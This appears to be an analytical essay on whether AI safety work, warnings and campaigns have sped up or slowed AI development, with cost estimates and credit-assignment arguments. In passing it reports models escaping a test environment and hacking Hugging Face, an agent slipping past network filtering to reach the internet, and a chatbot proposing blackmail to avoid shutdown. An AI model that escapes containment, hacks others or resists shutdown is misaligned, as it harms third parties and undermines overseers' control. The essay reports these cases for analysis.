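Some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July. Nolan quotes a popular commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who asked whether the pauses were a "success story" for the statement. The signatories included Jared Kaplan, whose scaling laws had encouraged OpenAI to build GPT-3. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that each company was under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research, in case people needed them, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause.

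The hacking incidents are a more obvious cause of the pause. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even a company unconcerned about extinction would have had good reasons to respond, including lawsuits and nervous customers.

Safety work probably affected how OpenAI responded to these incidents. Its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules it had already adopted, requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even one it doesn't plan to release. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. Without such a rule, OpenAI might have fixed the hole its models had escaped through and resumed training within days.

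OpenAI's September pause has a similar history. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an AI agent found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot. In its safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. After that assumption failed, OpenAI stopped the run and then paused its other work with its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

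A court filing by Florida's attorney general may also have contributed to OpenAI's pause in training. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused its most advanced training after the filing. This timing doesn't show that the filing caused the pause, and the network failure is enough to explain it.

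### How much time the pauses cost

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI was one of four equal labs and its chips were idle on those days, the square-root formula implies that the field lost a little over three days of progress.

The actual loss could be smaller, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August and its staff could work on other things. It could also be larger, because the biggest run stayed on hold after the two weeks. Anthropic's pauses add to the total, but the delay until January is hard to measure without knowing when the company had planned to start. Researchers can also use the wait to improve existing models or plan the next one, so starting a training run a month late may delay the resulting model by less than a month.

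New safeguards can slow development even after training resumes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stricter security. The company also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If running those models took up a quarter of OpenAI's research computing (an invented figure), and its total computing power stayed the same, the company's pace would fall by about 2.4 per cent, or nine days a year. At that rate, the monitoring would delay OpenAI as much in three years as both of its pauses did.

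Some of this spending could speed up AI development later. A company will sell its model more easily if it can show that the model won't attack other people's computers, just as polite chatbots were easier to sell than rude ones.

### The September agreement to slow down

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay proposing that AI companies slow down together. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds in nine hours.

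Agreement in principle does not by itself slow AI development. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. It also reports that OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. That decision may have delayed a large amount of new funding, although OpenAI could still raise money privately.

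Antitrust law is another obstacle because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit competition. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they think a joint slowdown would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

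The companies' statements are an unreliable guide to their pace. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had disclosed a pause of several weeks, and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported the longer delay in November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Until then, outsiders must largely rely on each company's own account of how much it has paused.

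### Bills and lawsuits

Warnings about AI have led to proposals for much stricter laws. One was the California bill on safety tests, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Air Street Press notes that big technology companies had either opposed the bill or lobbied hard to weaken it.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Safety campaigners can claim some influence on the bill, since the idea of banning superintelligence comes from their arguments. Sanders has also appeared in a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security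 team and founded the nonprofit Palisade Research.

The bill has not become law, so it has not directly delayed anything. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but they would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. A company that expects a ban may even hurry to finish its next model before the ban takes effect.

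On 12 November Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. The nonprofits say they were harmed too, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI.

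The complaint relies partly on statements by the companies' leaders. Bot Mutiny lists Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Altman's remark in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. Critics such as Ryan Calo have called this kind of talk great marketing, but people who want to shut down the companies' research now also use it as evidence.

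The lawsuit is good evidence that warnings can help opponents of AI companies, but not that warnings have delayed AI development. No court had ruled on it by 13 November, and Florida's motion against OpenAI was also still pending. The nonprofits also cite cyberattacks by AI systems, so they might have sued without any quotations from executives. One unwanted effect of the case could be that company lawyers advise executives to stop talking about catastrophe in public.

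### Public opposition

The most successful public opposition to the AI industry has been local. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These votes could slow AI development if companies can't build as quickly elsewhere.

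Warnings about AI risk deserve little credit for the results, because opponents mostly objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, as people do with many large buildings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans concerned about AI safety. The research found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The foundation had no obvious reason to understate public interest in its own cause.

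Some opponents of regulation credit safety campaigners with much more influence. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. He runs his own political fund and benefits from presenting public anger as the work of a small group, so his claim needs as much checking as campaigners' claims about their own influence.

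Campaigners are reaching more people than before. In 2025 and 2026, the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew a little more than 8,000 views between them, while a single video it paid someone else to make drew 1.6 million. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and it reached 10 million views.

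A viewer might come away wanting stricter laws, or just impressed by how clever the chatbot was. View counts can't distinguish between these reactions, but the randomised test suggested earlier for investors would work for voters too. Publicity can also create opponents. Merve Hickok, who heads a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that money from the rival camps had polarised the field, and that the Trump administration now treats AI safety as something to push back against.

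### Careers that might have gone into capabilities

Safety programmes may slow AI by occupying people who would otherwise have made it more powerful. MATS asked the 63 participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they would most likely have been doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answers were:

| What they would have done instead | Share |
|---|---|
| Alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
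| A job at a technology company outside alignment | 21% |
| Alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Classes | 13% |

The 21 per cent, about 13 people, is the closest figure here to a count of capabilities workers diverted into safety, but most technology companies don't train frontier models. One participant mentioned a "regular software development job", and another expected to work in machine learning, publishing papers or developing products. A third thought they would have become a research engineer at an AI lab, but said this "may not have been realistic".

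The question also covered only one winter. Almost half the participants were students, and someone who skipped an internship to join MATS might still take a job at the same company a year later. People are poor at predicting what they would have done, and these participants were answering the organisation that had just given them a place. Even if all 13 would have gone to frontier labs, the labs could have hired other people for most of those jobs.

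If about 10 per cent of technical fellows end up in capabilities work, as the better estimates for MATS alumni suggest, around six people from a group this size would do so. For the programme to keep as many people out of capabilities work as it sends in, about half of the 13 would have to be people who would otherwise have made a career of it. This is possible, but the survey provides no evidence for it.

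Resignations are better evidence because the person was already doing the work. But Jacob Coxon's employer may have replaced him after he resigned in September, and what he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic may have influenced him more than anything safety campaigners wrote.

Data on rejected job offers would be more informative than a question about a hypothetical winter. MATS could ask participants whether they had turned down a capabilities job because they were worried about AI risk, then ask again five years later whether they had stayed out of capabilities work. It could also ask the companies whether and how quickly they had filled the jobs. A job that stayed empty for a year would be much stronger evidence of a delay than one filled within a week by someone equally good.

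## How the size of these effects can be estimated

A fellow who takes a capabilities job can be compared with an 11-day pause in training at OpenAI by estimating how many days each shifts AI timelines. This is the most convenient unit because it also works for money, publicity and new companies. Gooen and Shovelain's *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* instead used a "leakage ratio" to limit how much general AI knowledge a project could produce, per unit of knowledge about making AI safe, before it did more harm than good. But nobody knows how to count units of knowledge, and a number of days is easier to interpret.

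### A formula for the timeline shift

A rough estimate multiplies four numbers:

shift = s × e × n × T

- s is the extra people or money as a share of what the field already has.
- e is the responsiveness of progress to that input, meaning how many per cent faster AI advances when the input grows by 1 per cent. Economists call this an elasticity.
- n is the part of the extra input that would not have come anyway. It is 1 if none of it would have come and 0 if all of it would.
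- T is how long the increase lasts.

Suppose a safety programme adds 5 people to a field of 10,000 capabilities researchers, so s is 0.05 per cent. Paul Christiano has guessed that 10 per cent more people doing capabilities work would speed up progress by about 3 per cent, which makes e 0.3. Progress is then 0.015 per cent faster, which over five years (about 43,800 hours) brings AI forward by about 6.6 hours. If each of the five had an even chance of ending up in capabilities work anyway, n is 0.5 and the shift is 3.3 hours.

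The answer is much larger if one of the five founds a successful lab, or if a warning changes what investors believe. The figures in this table are also invented, except that the 0.5 for computing power comes from the square-root formula:

| Case | s | e | n | T | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary researchers | 0.05% more researchers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 5 years | 3.3 hours |
| A founder whose lab adds research computing | 5% more computing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 years | 23 days |
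| Investors who pay for more research computing and would never have done so otherwise | 10% more computing | 0.5 | 1 | 5 years | 3 months |
| Investors who would have paid for the same computing three months later | 10% more computing | 0.5 | 1 | 3 months | 4.6 days |

The founder has about 170 times the effect of the five ordinary researchers, and the lasting change in investors' beliefs has more than 600 times their effect. A programme that counts only its ordinary alumni could therefore miss nearly all of its effect on AI progress, even if the count is perfect.

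In the last row, n is 1, even though the money would have come anyway, because the short T already accounts for that. Lowering n as well would count that replaceability twice.

For some safety work, n may be close to zero. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI companies fund safety research until another dollar spent on it is worth no more to them than another dollar spent on capabilities research. An employee who trains models not to take harmful actions is then mostly doing what the company would have paid someone else to do, so most of the extra sales would have happened anyway. The argument is weaker for work that companies don't yet find profitable. Christiano says his team developed RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have developed it once it did. If so, his team changed when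 RLHF was developed, and the estimate depends on T.

### What economists know about adding researchers

Christiano's 0.3 was a guess, but it can be compared with some economic evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that, under standard assumptions, an input's elasticity equals its share of costs. If another dollar spent on chips produced more research than another dollar spent on salaries, a sensible company would move money from salaries to chips until an extra dollar produced the same amount of research either way. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests an elasticity of about 0.33 for researchers.

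This is the elasticity of research effort, but AI also improves because companies train models with more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, while the computing power used for training grows four to five times. Better algorithms would then account for a little over 40 per cent of the combined growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If extra researchers improve only the algorithms, e falls from 0.33 to about 0.14. A commenter on Conjecture's post gave a lower share, estimating that capabilities research makes up less than 30 per cent of everything that brings AI closer, including cheaper chips, experience with products and growth in people's skills.

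*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes a meta-analysis of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. One explanation is what economists call the "stepping on toes" effect, in which extra researchers get in each other's way. Research is hard to divide among more people working at the same time, and two labs may spend a month testing the same idea.

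*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older estimates of how strongly the production of new ideas responds to research labour. Most are between 0.1 and 0.5, although one study's range goes up to 0.85. Before adjusting for replaceability, the five trainees would bring AI forward by 2.2 hours if e is 0.1 and by 11 hours if it is 0.5. Several of these studies used patents and others compared whole countries, so they are only a loose guide to a few AI labs.

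How much extra researchers help also depends on whether they can make up for a shortage of chips. A good researcher might design a small experiment that answers the same question as a large one. But if researchers eventually have to test each idea on a large model, the extra ones will mostly wait for computing time.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between people and chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the labs' mix of the two changed as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity above 1 means that people and chips are substitutes, while one below 1 means that they are complements, so more of one does little good without more of the other.

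Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they used total research computing, which would mean that researchers could readily replace chips. The estimate was about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest models. At zero, extra researchers produce no extra progress unless the lab can also run more large experiments. The five trainees might then have no effect, and money for chips would matter much more.

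Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, and some of their inputs were rough. They assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years. But Whitfill and Wu say that if it changed a lot, their result for large experiments could be badly wrong.

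### Christiano's one per cent

Christiano used similar reasoning to guess that if safety researchers made up a tenth of the field and ignored side effects, they would speed up progress by less than 1 per cent. He expected 10 per cent more people doing capabilities work to speed it up by only about 3 per cent, because of crowding and the importance of computing power. He expected a smaller effect from safety researchers because they aren't trying to speed anything up. He called this a rough argument and said the facts of a particular case could overturn it.

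One person replied that safety researchers have had some of the most valuable ideas in AI. This person thought that people who worry about general AI are unusually good at imagining it, and look for more interesting designs than just larger versions of the same model. Their main example was Christiano's own work on human feedback. Christiano answered that most clever ideas are irrelevant to progress, whether they come from safety researchers or anyone else.

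Someone else objected to the comparison with all AI researchers, since most of them aren't trying to build general AI. If only 1,000 of the 10,000 capabilities researchers matter, five more people are 0.5 per cent of the total, and the estimated shift, before accounting for replaceability, is 66 hours instead of 6.6.

Christiano's estimate of his own influence supports the view that a few people can speed up AI far more than their number suggests. By the formula, an average researcher in a field of 10,000 brings AI forward by about an hour in four years. Christiano estimated that his own work at OpenAI brought it forward by a few days, which is dozens of times as much. His one per cent is therefore a reasonable guess for a large group of ordinary safety researchers, but a poor one for a small field that includes several people like him.

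### Spending brought forward and spending added

The difference between three months and 4.6 days in the table depends entirely on what the investors would have done without the warning. A warning adds spending if it persuades people who would never otherwise have considered funding AI, but it only brings spending forward if it persuades them in January and a new product would have done so in April.

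The effect is smaller still if the investor has a fixed sum to give. Suppose she pays a company $50 million in January instead of April, and the company spends it all on one project. The project finishes three months earlier, but she has no money left to give in April. By the end of the following year, the company has done about the same amount of research either way. It may have done slightly less, because computing gets cheaper over time and $50 million buys less of it in January than in April. Early spending has a lasting effect mainly if the results persuade other people to invest.

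Conjecture expects small early effects to grow through compounding. Its example is a discovery that brings an extra $2 billion of investment into AI capabilities. If that money compounds at 20 per cent a year, it becomes about $12.4 billion after ten years.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has worked at DeepMind, replied that this doesn't make the timeline shift any larger if the whole field grows exponentially. The shift is the time everyone else would have needed to make the same amount of progress. For example, if the field already spends $600 billion a year and that spending also grows at 20 per cent, the extra $2 billion puts the field just under a week ahead. Ten years later the extra $2 billion has grown to $12.4 billion, but that is still a third of one per cent of the total, so the field is still just under a week ahead.

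Conjecture illustrated its argument with a graph in which a "small" early advance made dangerous AI arrive much sooner. Shah pointed out that everyone else would need between a third and a half of the time left before dangerous AI to match the advance in the graph. Conjecture answered that it meant the graph only as a reminder that effects compound, and that people acting today can't easily tell which of their actions are small. That is a fair warning about underestimating s, but Shah is right about the arithmetic.

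A head start can also shrink. Christiano guessed that half of a day gained in 2023 would later be lost, partly because making chips and training new researchers take time whatever happens. But a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies develop, found in unpublished data on AI and other technologies that large advances didn't seem to change the rate of later progress. That would mean a head start lasts in full, though the researcher called the work "super preliminary".

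The formula may also overstate the effect of an increase that lasts for years, because a field that moves faster uses up its easy discoveries sooner. In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration, both research effort and the efficiency of algorithms triple each year. On those figures, a permanent 1 per cent increase in research effort would eventually make algorithms 1 per cent more efficient than they would otherwise have been, and the gap would grow no further. At that rate of improvement, 1 per cent is a little over three days of progress. The investors' lasting 10 per cent increase would then bring AI forward by a month at most, instead of three.

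### Attention in 2012 and in 2026

An extra researcher or dollar was a much larger share of the field in 2012 than it is now. Stanford HAI reports that private investment in AI grew by 127.5 per cent in 2025. An extra $1 billion would have been about 0.66 per cent of the total in 2024 and 0.29 per cent in 2025.

The same applies to people. Suppose only 200 people were seriously trying to build general AI in 2012. Five more would have been 2.5 per cent of the total, and with the other numbers unchanged they would have brought AI forward by almost seven days, compared with 3.3 hours for five people added to a field of 10,000. Even if nine tenths of that head start had since disappeared, about 16 hours would remain, still five times the effect in the larger field.

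Warnings were probably harder to replace in 2012 too, because without them someone like Jaan Tallinn might not have heard for years that AI could soon transform the world. By 2026 an investor can hardly avoid the idea. But a warning in 2012 could attract money only if there was a company to invest in, and there were very few. The typical warning may have had no effect in either year, but the chance of a very large effect was higher in 2012.

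An estimate of how many days AI development was sped up also needs to include when the speedup happened, because a larger speedup isn't necessarily more harmful. Christiano thought faster progress was probably good for the world until around the time of GPT-3. He argued that if OpenAI had somehow built GPT-3 in 2010, people would have had longer to respond to the danger, and later progress would have been slower because companies would already have been training larger models. In his example, gaining half a year later makes up for losing a year now if the later time is twice as valuable.

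### When AI does some of the research

Headcounts are becoming a worse measure of research effort as AI models do more of the research. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

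If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, the formula gives the same answer, because a new recruit also becomes twice as productive. The answer changes if AI agents do research that nobody has to direct. Suppose agents do as much work as 30,000 people alongside the 10,000 human researchers. Five more people are then 0.0125 per cent of the total, and the shift before adjusting for replaceability falls from 6.6 hours to 1.6.

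However, the people could also become more valuable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many interdependent tasks, only some of which AI can do. If agents finish their tasks very quickly, progress depends on how fast people do the rest, so an extra person who can do those tasks may add more than before. But the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks as AI improves. A headcount estimate could therefore be too high or too low, depending on which effect is stronger.

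AI's growing role in research probably makes investment more important relative to recruitment, because a company can now buy research labour as computing power. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents and similar work had grown 100-fold in six months. They also report that technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI had made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 4. The large gap between these answers shows that any estimate of total research effort is now very uncertain.

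AI research done by AI could also make the formula unusable. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI, made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual figure at roughly 9 per cent, but it has been rising. While it stays below 15 per cent, an extra push speeds up progress without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. If it passed that threshold, e would change from month to month, and a fixed number would no longer be useful.

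### Dividing the credit

Adding up each person's effect on AI timelines can give a total that is far too large, as with the two co-founders in the argument over ChatGPT's $10 billion. Suppose Ada and Ben start a lab that brings AI forward by 20 days, and neither could have started it alone. Each has a counterfactual effect of 20 days, so adding their effects gives 40 days, twice the lab's actual effect.

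Both calculations are correct. Each estimates what would happen if one person were missing and the other stayed, so both include the whole lab. Similarly, if a safety programme, an early donor and a famous researcher were all necessary for a lab, an estimate of the full effect of any one of them would include the whole lab.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total so that the shares always add up. To calculate it, imagine that the people join one at a time, and record how much the result changes when each person arrives. Then take the average over every possible order:

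| Order of joining | Ada adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, then Ben | 0 days | 20 days |
| Ben, then Ada | 20 days | 0 days |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 days | 10 days |

Counterfactual effects can also add up to less than the total effect. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2 and release it, when one copy is enough to do all the damage. The damage would have happened even if any one of them had not released a copy, so each person's counterfactual effect is zero. The Shapley value gives each person a tenth of the blame.

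Real cases often combine both problems. Suppose Ada can start the lab alone if she has money, and either of two investors could provide all of it. Her counterfactual effect is 20 days, and each investor's is zero because the other would have paid. The Shapley values are 13.3 days for Ada and 3.3 days for each investor. An investor who claims to be replaceable is right that withdrawing alone would have changed nothing, but the lab could not have started if both investors had withdrawn.

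Sempere thinks people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect. He imagines twenty people who can either join one project worth 100 units, which needs all of them, or each do a separate project worth 10. Anyone who looks only at their own counterfactual effect will prefer the joint project, since 100 is more than 10. But the separate projects are worth 200 in total. With Shapley values, each person is credited with an equal share of the joint project, which is 5 units, and so chooses the separate project worth 10. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for cases that involve cooperation.

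One critic replied that Shapley values help people decide what to fund only indirectly, by showing who has a good record, and that the solution is to predict other people's behaviour better. In Sempere's example, people who could talk to each other would also see that twenty separate projects were better.

The critic is right about a single decision. If Ada refuses to start the lab and Ben has no other partner, AI arrives 20 days later, not 10. But a funder who wants to know how much the whole safety field has sped up AI can't add up answers like Ada's, because that would count the same lab several times. The funder could instead estimate what would have happened without the field, or add up Shapley values, which avoid this double counting. Each person's share would still depend on whether the calculation treats OpenAI as one participant or as several hundred employees.

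## Whether these effects should count against a single research result

A safety researcher can't decide whether to publish a paper from an estimate of how much her whole field has changed AI timelines. Her paper will probably shift them by minutes at most, but it might be the rare one that leads to a new company. She could leave diffuse effects out of the decision, weigh them against the paper's benefits, or hold someone else responsible for them, such as whoever runs the press campaign or whoever funds the research.

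### Leaving diffuse effects out

Dan Hendrycks wants safety researchers to avoid raising general capabilities, but he counts only the gains they can measure. He accepts that companies are more likely to deploy a system they regard as safe, so safety work could bring danger sooner without making any model more capable. He thinks this effect is very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly.

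He also thinks the objection "proves too much", because it would be a reason to give up on safety work or keep it secret. Any discussion of existential risk might draw attention to AI, and that attention might bring investment.

Hendrycks's rule is practical because a researcher can apply it before she publishes. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues developed a way to check whether a safety test mostly measures capability. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety test.

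MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers suit people's preferences, had a 78.7 per cent correlation with the capability score. The ordinary capability tests correlated less with each other, at 67.5 per cent on average, so a high MT-Bench score is poor evidence of safety specifically. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict by argument alone which safety tests would have low correlations. This supports Hendrycks's preference for measurement, although these correlations were measured for tests, not for individual papers.

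Paul Christiano objected that even the technical side of the rule is less clear than it looks. He argued that unreliable answers stop companies from using AI for many purposes, so research that makes models more honest or robust also makes them more valuable. Hendrycks replied that a more valuable model isn't necessarily more capable. He distinguished honesty, which means reporting what the model internally represents as true, from accuracy, which means being right. He also said he couldn't name a leading model that interpretability research had made more accurate, while Christiano thought the side effects of interpretability research were often far from zero.

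A more serious difficulty is that Hendrycks counts diffuse benefits. He and Mazeika call second-order effects on safety culture "integral to any successful effort toward risk reduction". They designed a form for researchers to explain how a paper affects existential risk, with one question about diffuse effects that reduce the risk and another about ways the work could hasten it. On their sample form for a theoretical paper about why AI systems might seek power, they credited the paper with building consensus that the problem is important, but wrote "N/A" for ways it could hasten risk. Yet a paper that convinces people AI might seek power could also convince some of them that AI will be powerful.

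Their other sample forms are less one-sided. In the form for a paper on detecting hidden malicious behaviour in models, they admit that reliable detection could make armies trust AI more and so encourage AI weapons. This harm is diffuse, so they do count diffuse harms when they can think of a specific one.

Scientists in other fields also count benefits more generously than harms. *The imagined scientist of science governance*, an interview study, describes a nanomedicine researcher who counted the long-term benefits of his work but considered only its immediate harms, because his project was too far from any application for long-term harms to matter. A consistent exclusion rule would also leave out diffuse benefits. Many safety papers would then be hard to justify, because they don't fix any particular system and are valuable mainly for what they teach other people.

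### Adding everything into one sum

Christiano suggested judging safety work by a formula:

value = safety progress − X × timeline acceleration

Christiano argued against judging projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities. He compared a project that produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities with one that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities, where a unit of either takes about the same labour to discover. The first has the better ratio, but he preferred the second. If a unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, and X is the harm from that acceleration measured in units of safety progress, the projects are worth 1 and 10 − X, so the second is better whenever X is less than 9.

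X is how much safety progress someone would give up to stop AI from arriving one day sooner. The formula can include investors' reactions along with technical side effects, and it allows a researcher to accept a small harm for a large benefit. Christiano thought that a flat ban on side effects treated avoiding them as a moral duty, and that most of the good arguments for strict duties didn't apply in this case. He said he hadn't seen reasonable rough calculations that justified so much concern about side effects.

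A simple way to estimate X is to assume that losing a day matters only because of the safety research that would have been done that day. A field of 1,100 full-time workers does about three person-years of work per calendar day, so X would be about three person-years per day. Speeding up AI development by a day would then be acceptable if it came with more than three person-years of additional safety progress.

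X depends heavily on the assumptions. If the lost day comes at the end, when the field might have 11,000 people, X is 30. If nine tenths of each day gained now disappears later because progress slows, which Christiano considered possible, X is effectively 0.3. Governments also lose time to pass laws, which raises X, but people with serious diseases may get treatments sooner, which lowers it. Someone who expects AI to be safe and very beneficial could reasonably think X is negative.

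People disagree about whether these effects should count against a single result largely because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, and it would be strange to expect a reviewer of one paper to resolve that. Safety progress is also hard to measure. Counting person-years, for example, shows how much people work but not how much they learn.

The few published estimates vary widely. In a comment on Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), someone at MATS estimated that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capabilities researchers, but added that one for every 10 "isn't crazy". In 2023, MATS had estimated one for every 5–10. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a project proposal, said that as far as its author knew, nobody had tried to answer the question systematically,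 and suggested that one to four people might spend up to two years on it. The author suspected that researchers were relaxed about side effects partly because they wanted to continue their own work and saw that nobody else was worried.

### Judging the launch or campaign separately

Adding up these effects doesn't show which decision should change. In the same discussion, Christiano said that people upset about ChatGPT should object to a lab deliberately creating hype for its own advantage, not to safety research that makes a product viable. He thought giving up the research would barely slow AI down and would have large downsides. Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude, which showed that a lab could do such research without creating hype.

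Another participant thought safety researchers had accelerated AI more than Christiano believed, but made a similar distinction. This person wasn't very concerned about researchers who worked quietly on their own ideas, and saw more danger in people who wanted to impress the leading labs or "wake up" the field to new kinds of AI design.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that there is special reason to treat a fully voluntary human act as the cause of what follows it, which supports holding the person who launches a product responsible. If someone knows a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens a neighbour's roof, people will say that he, not the hurricane, caused the collapse. By similar reasoning, an investor who reads a safety paper and then funds a frontier lab is responsible for what the lab does with her money.

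Someone who makes a harm possible can be responsible for it even if another person chooses to cause it. In a 1948 English case, a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief stole her jewellery. The court held the decorator liable, although the thief had acted freely, because the decorator had a duty to take reasonable care of the house. The decorator is more like a lab's publicity team than like a researcher who posts a paper, because the team chooses the message, knows investors will see it and can easily make it less exciting.

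The excuse is also weaker if the investor doesn't understand the danger, because an uninformed choice isn't fully voluntary. A campaign that advertises an AI system's power but not its risks is therefore more blameworthy than one that explains both, even if they raise the same amount of money.

Safety work can speed up deployment even without creating hype. Wei Dai's 2025 post *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI with obvious unsolved problems. Solving those problems may therefore bring the release forward while obscure and possibly worse problems remain. Dai concludes that work on the obvious problems has low or even negative value. Guest and colleagues describe a similar "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but not safe enough for the release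 to benefit society.

One critic was suspicious of Dai's argument because it blames someone for doing a good thing when other people respond badly. The critic thought capabilities research was different because it directly builds something dangerous. The reply was that a more capable model also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it. If other people's choices excuse the safety researcher, they may excuse many capabilities researchers too.

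This reply is a good reason not to treat an intervening choice as a complete excuse. But it doesn't make the two kinds of researcher equally responsible, because a capabilities researcher usually intends the model to become more powerful and can be much more confident that it will. Another critic doubted Dai's premise and expected companies under pressure to miss even obvious problems. If so, solving those problems wouldn't bring the release forward much.

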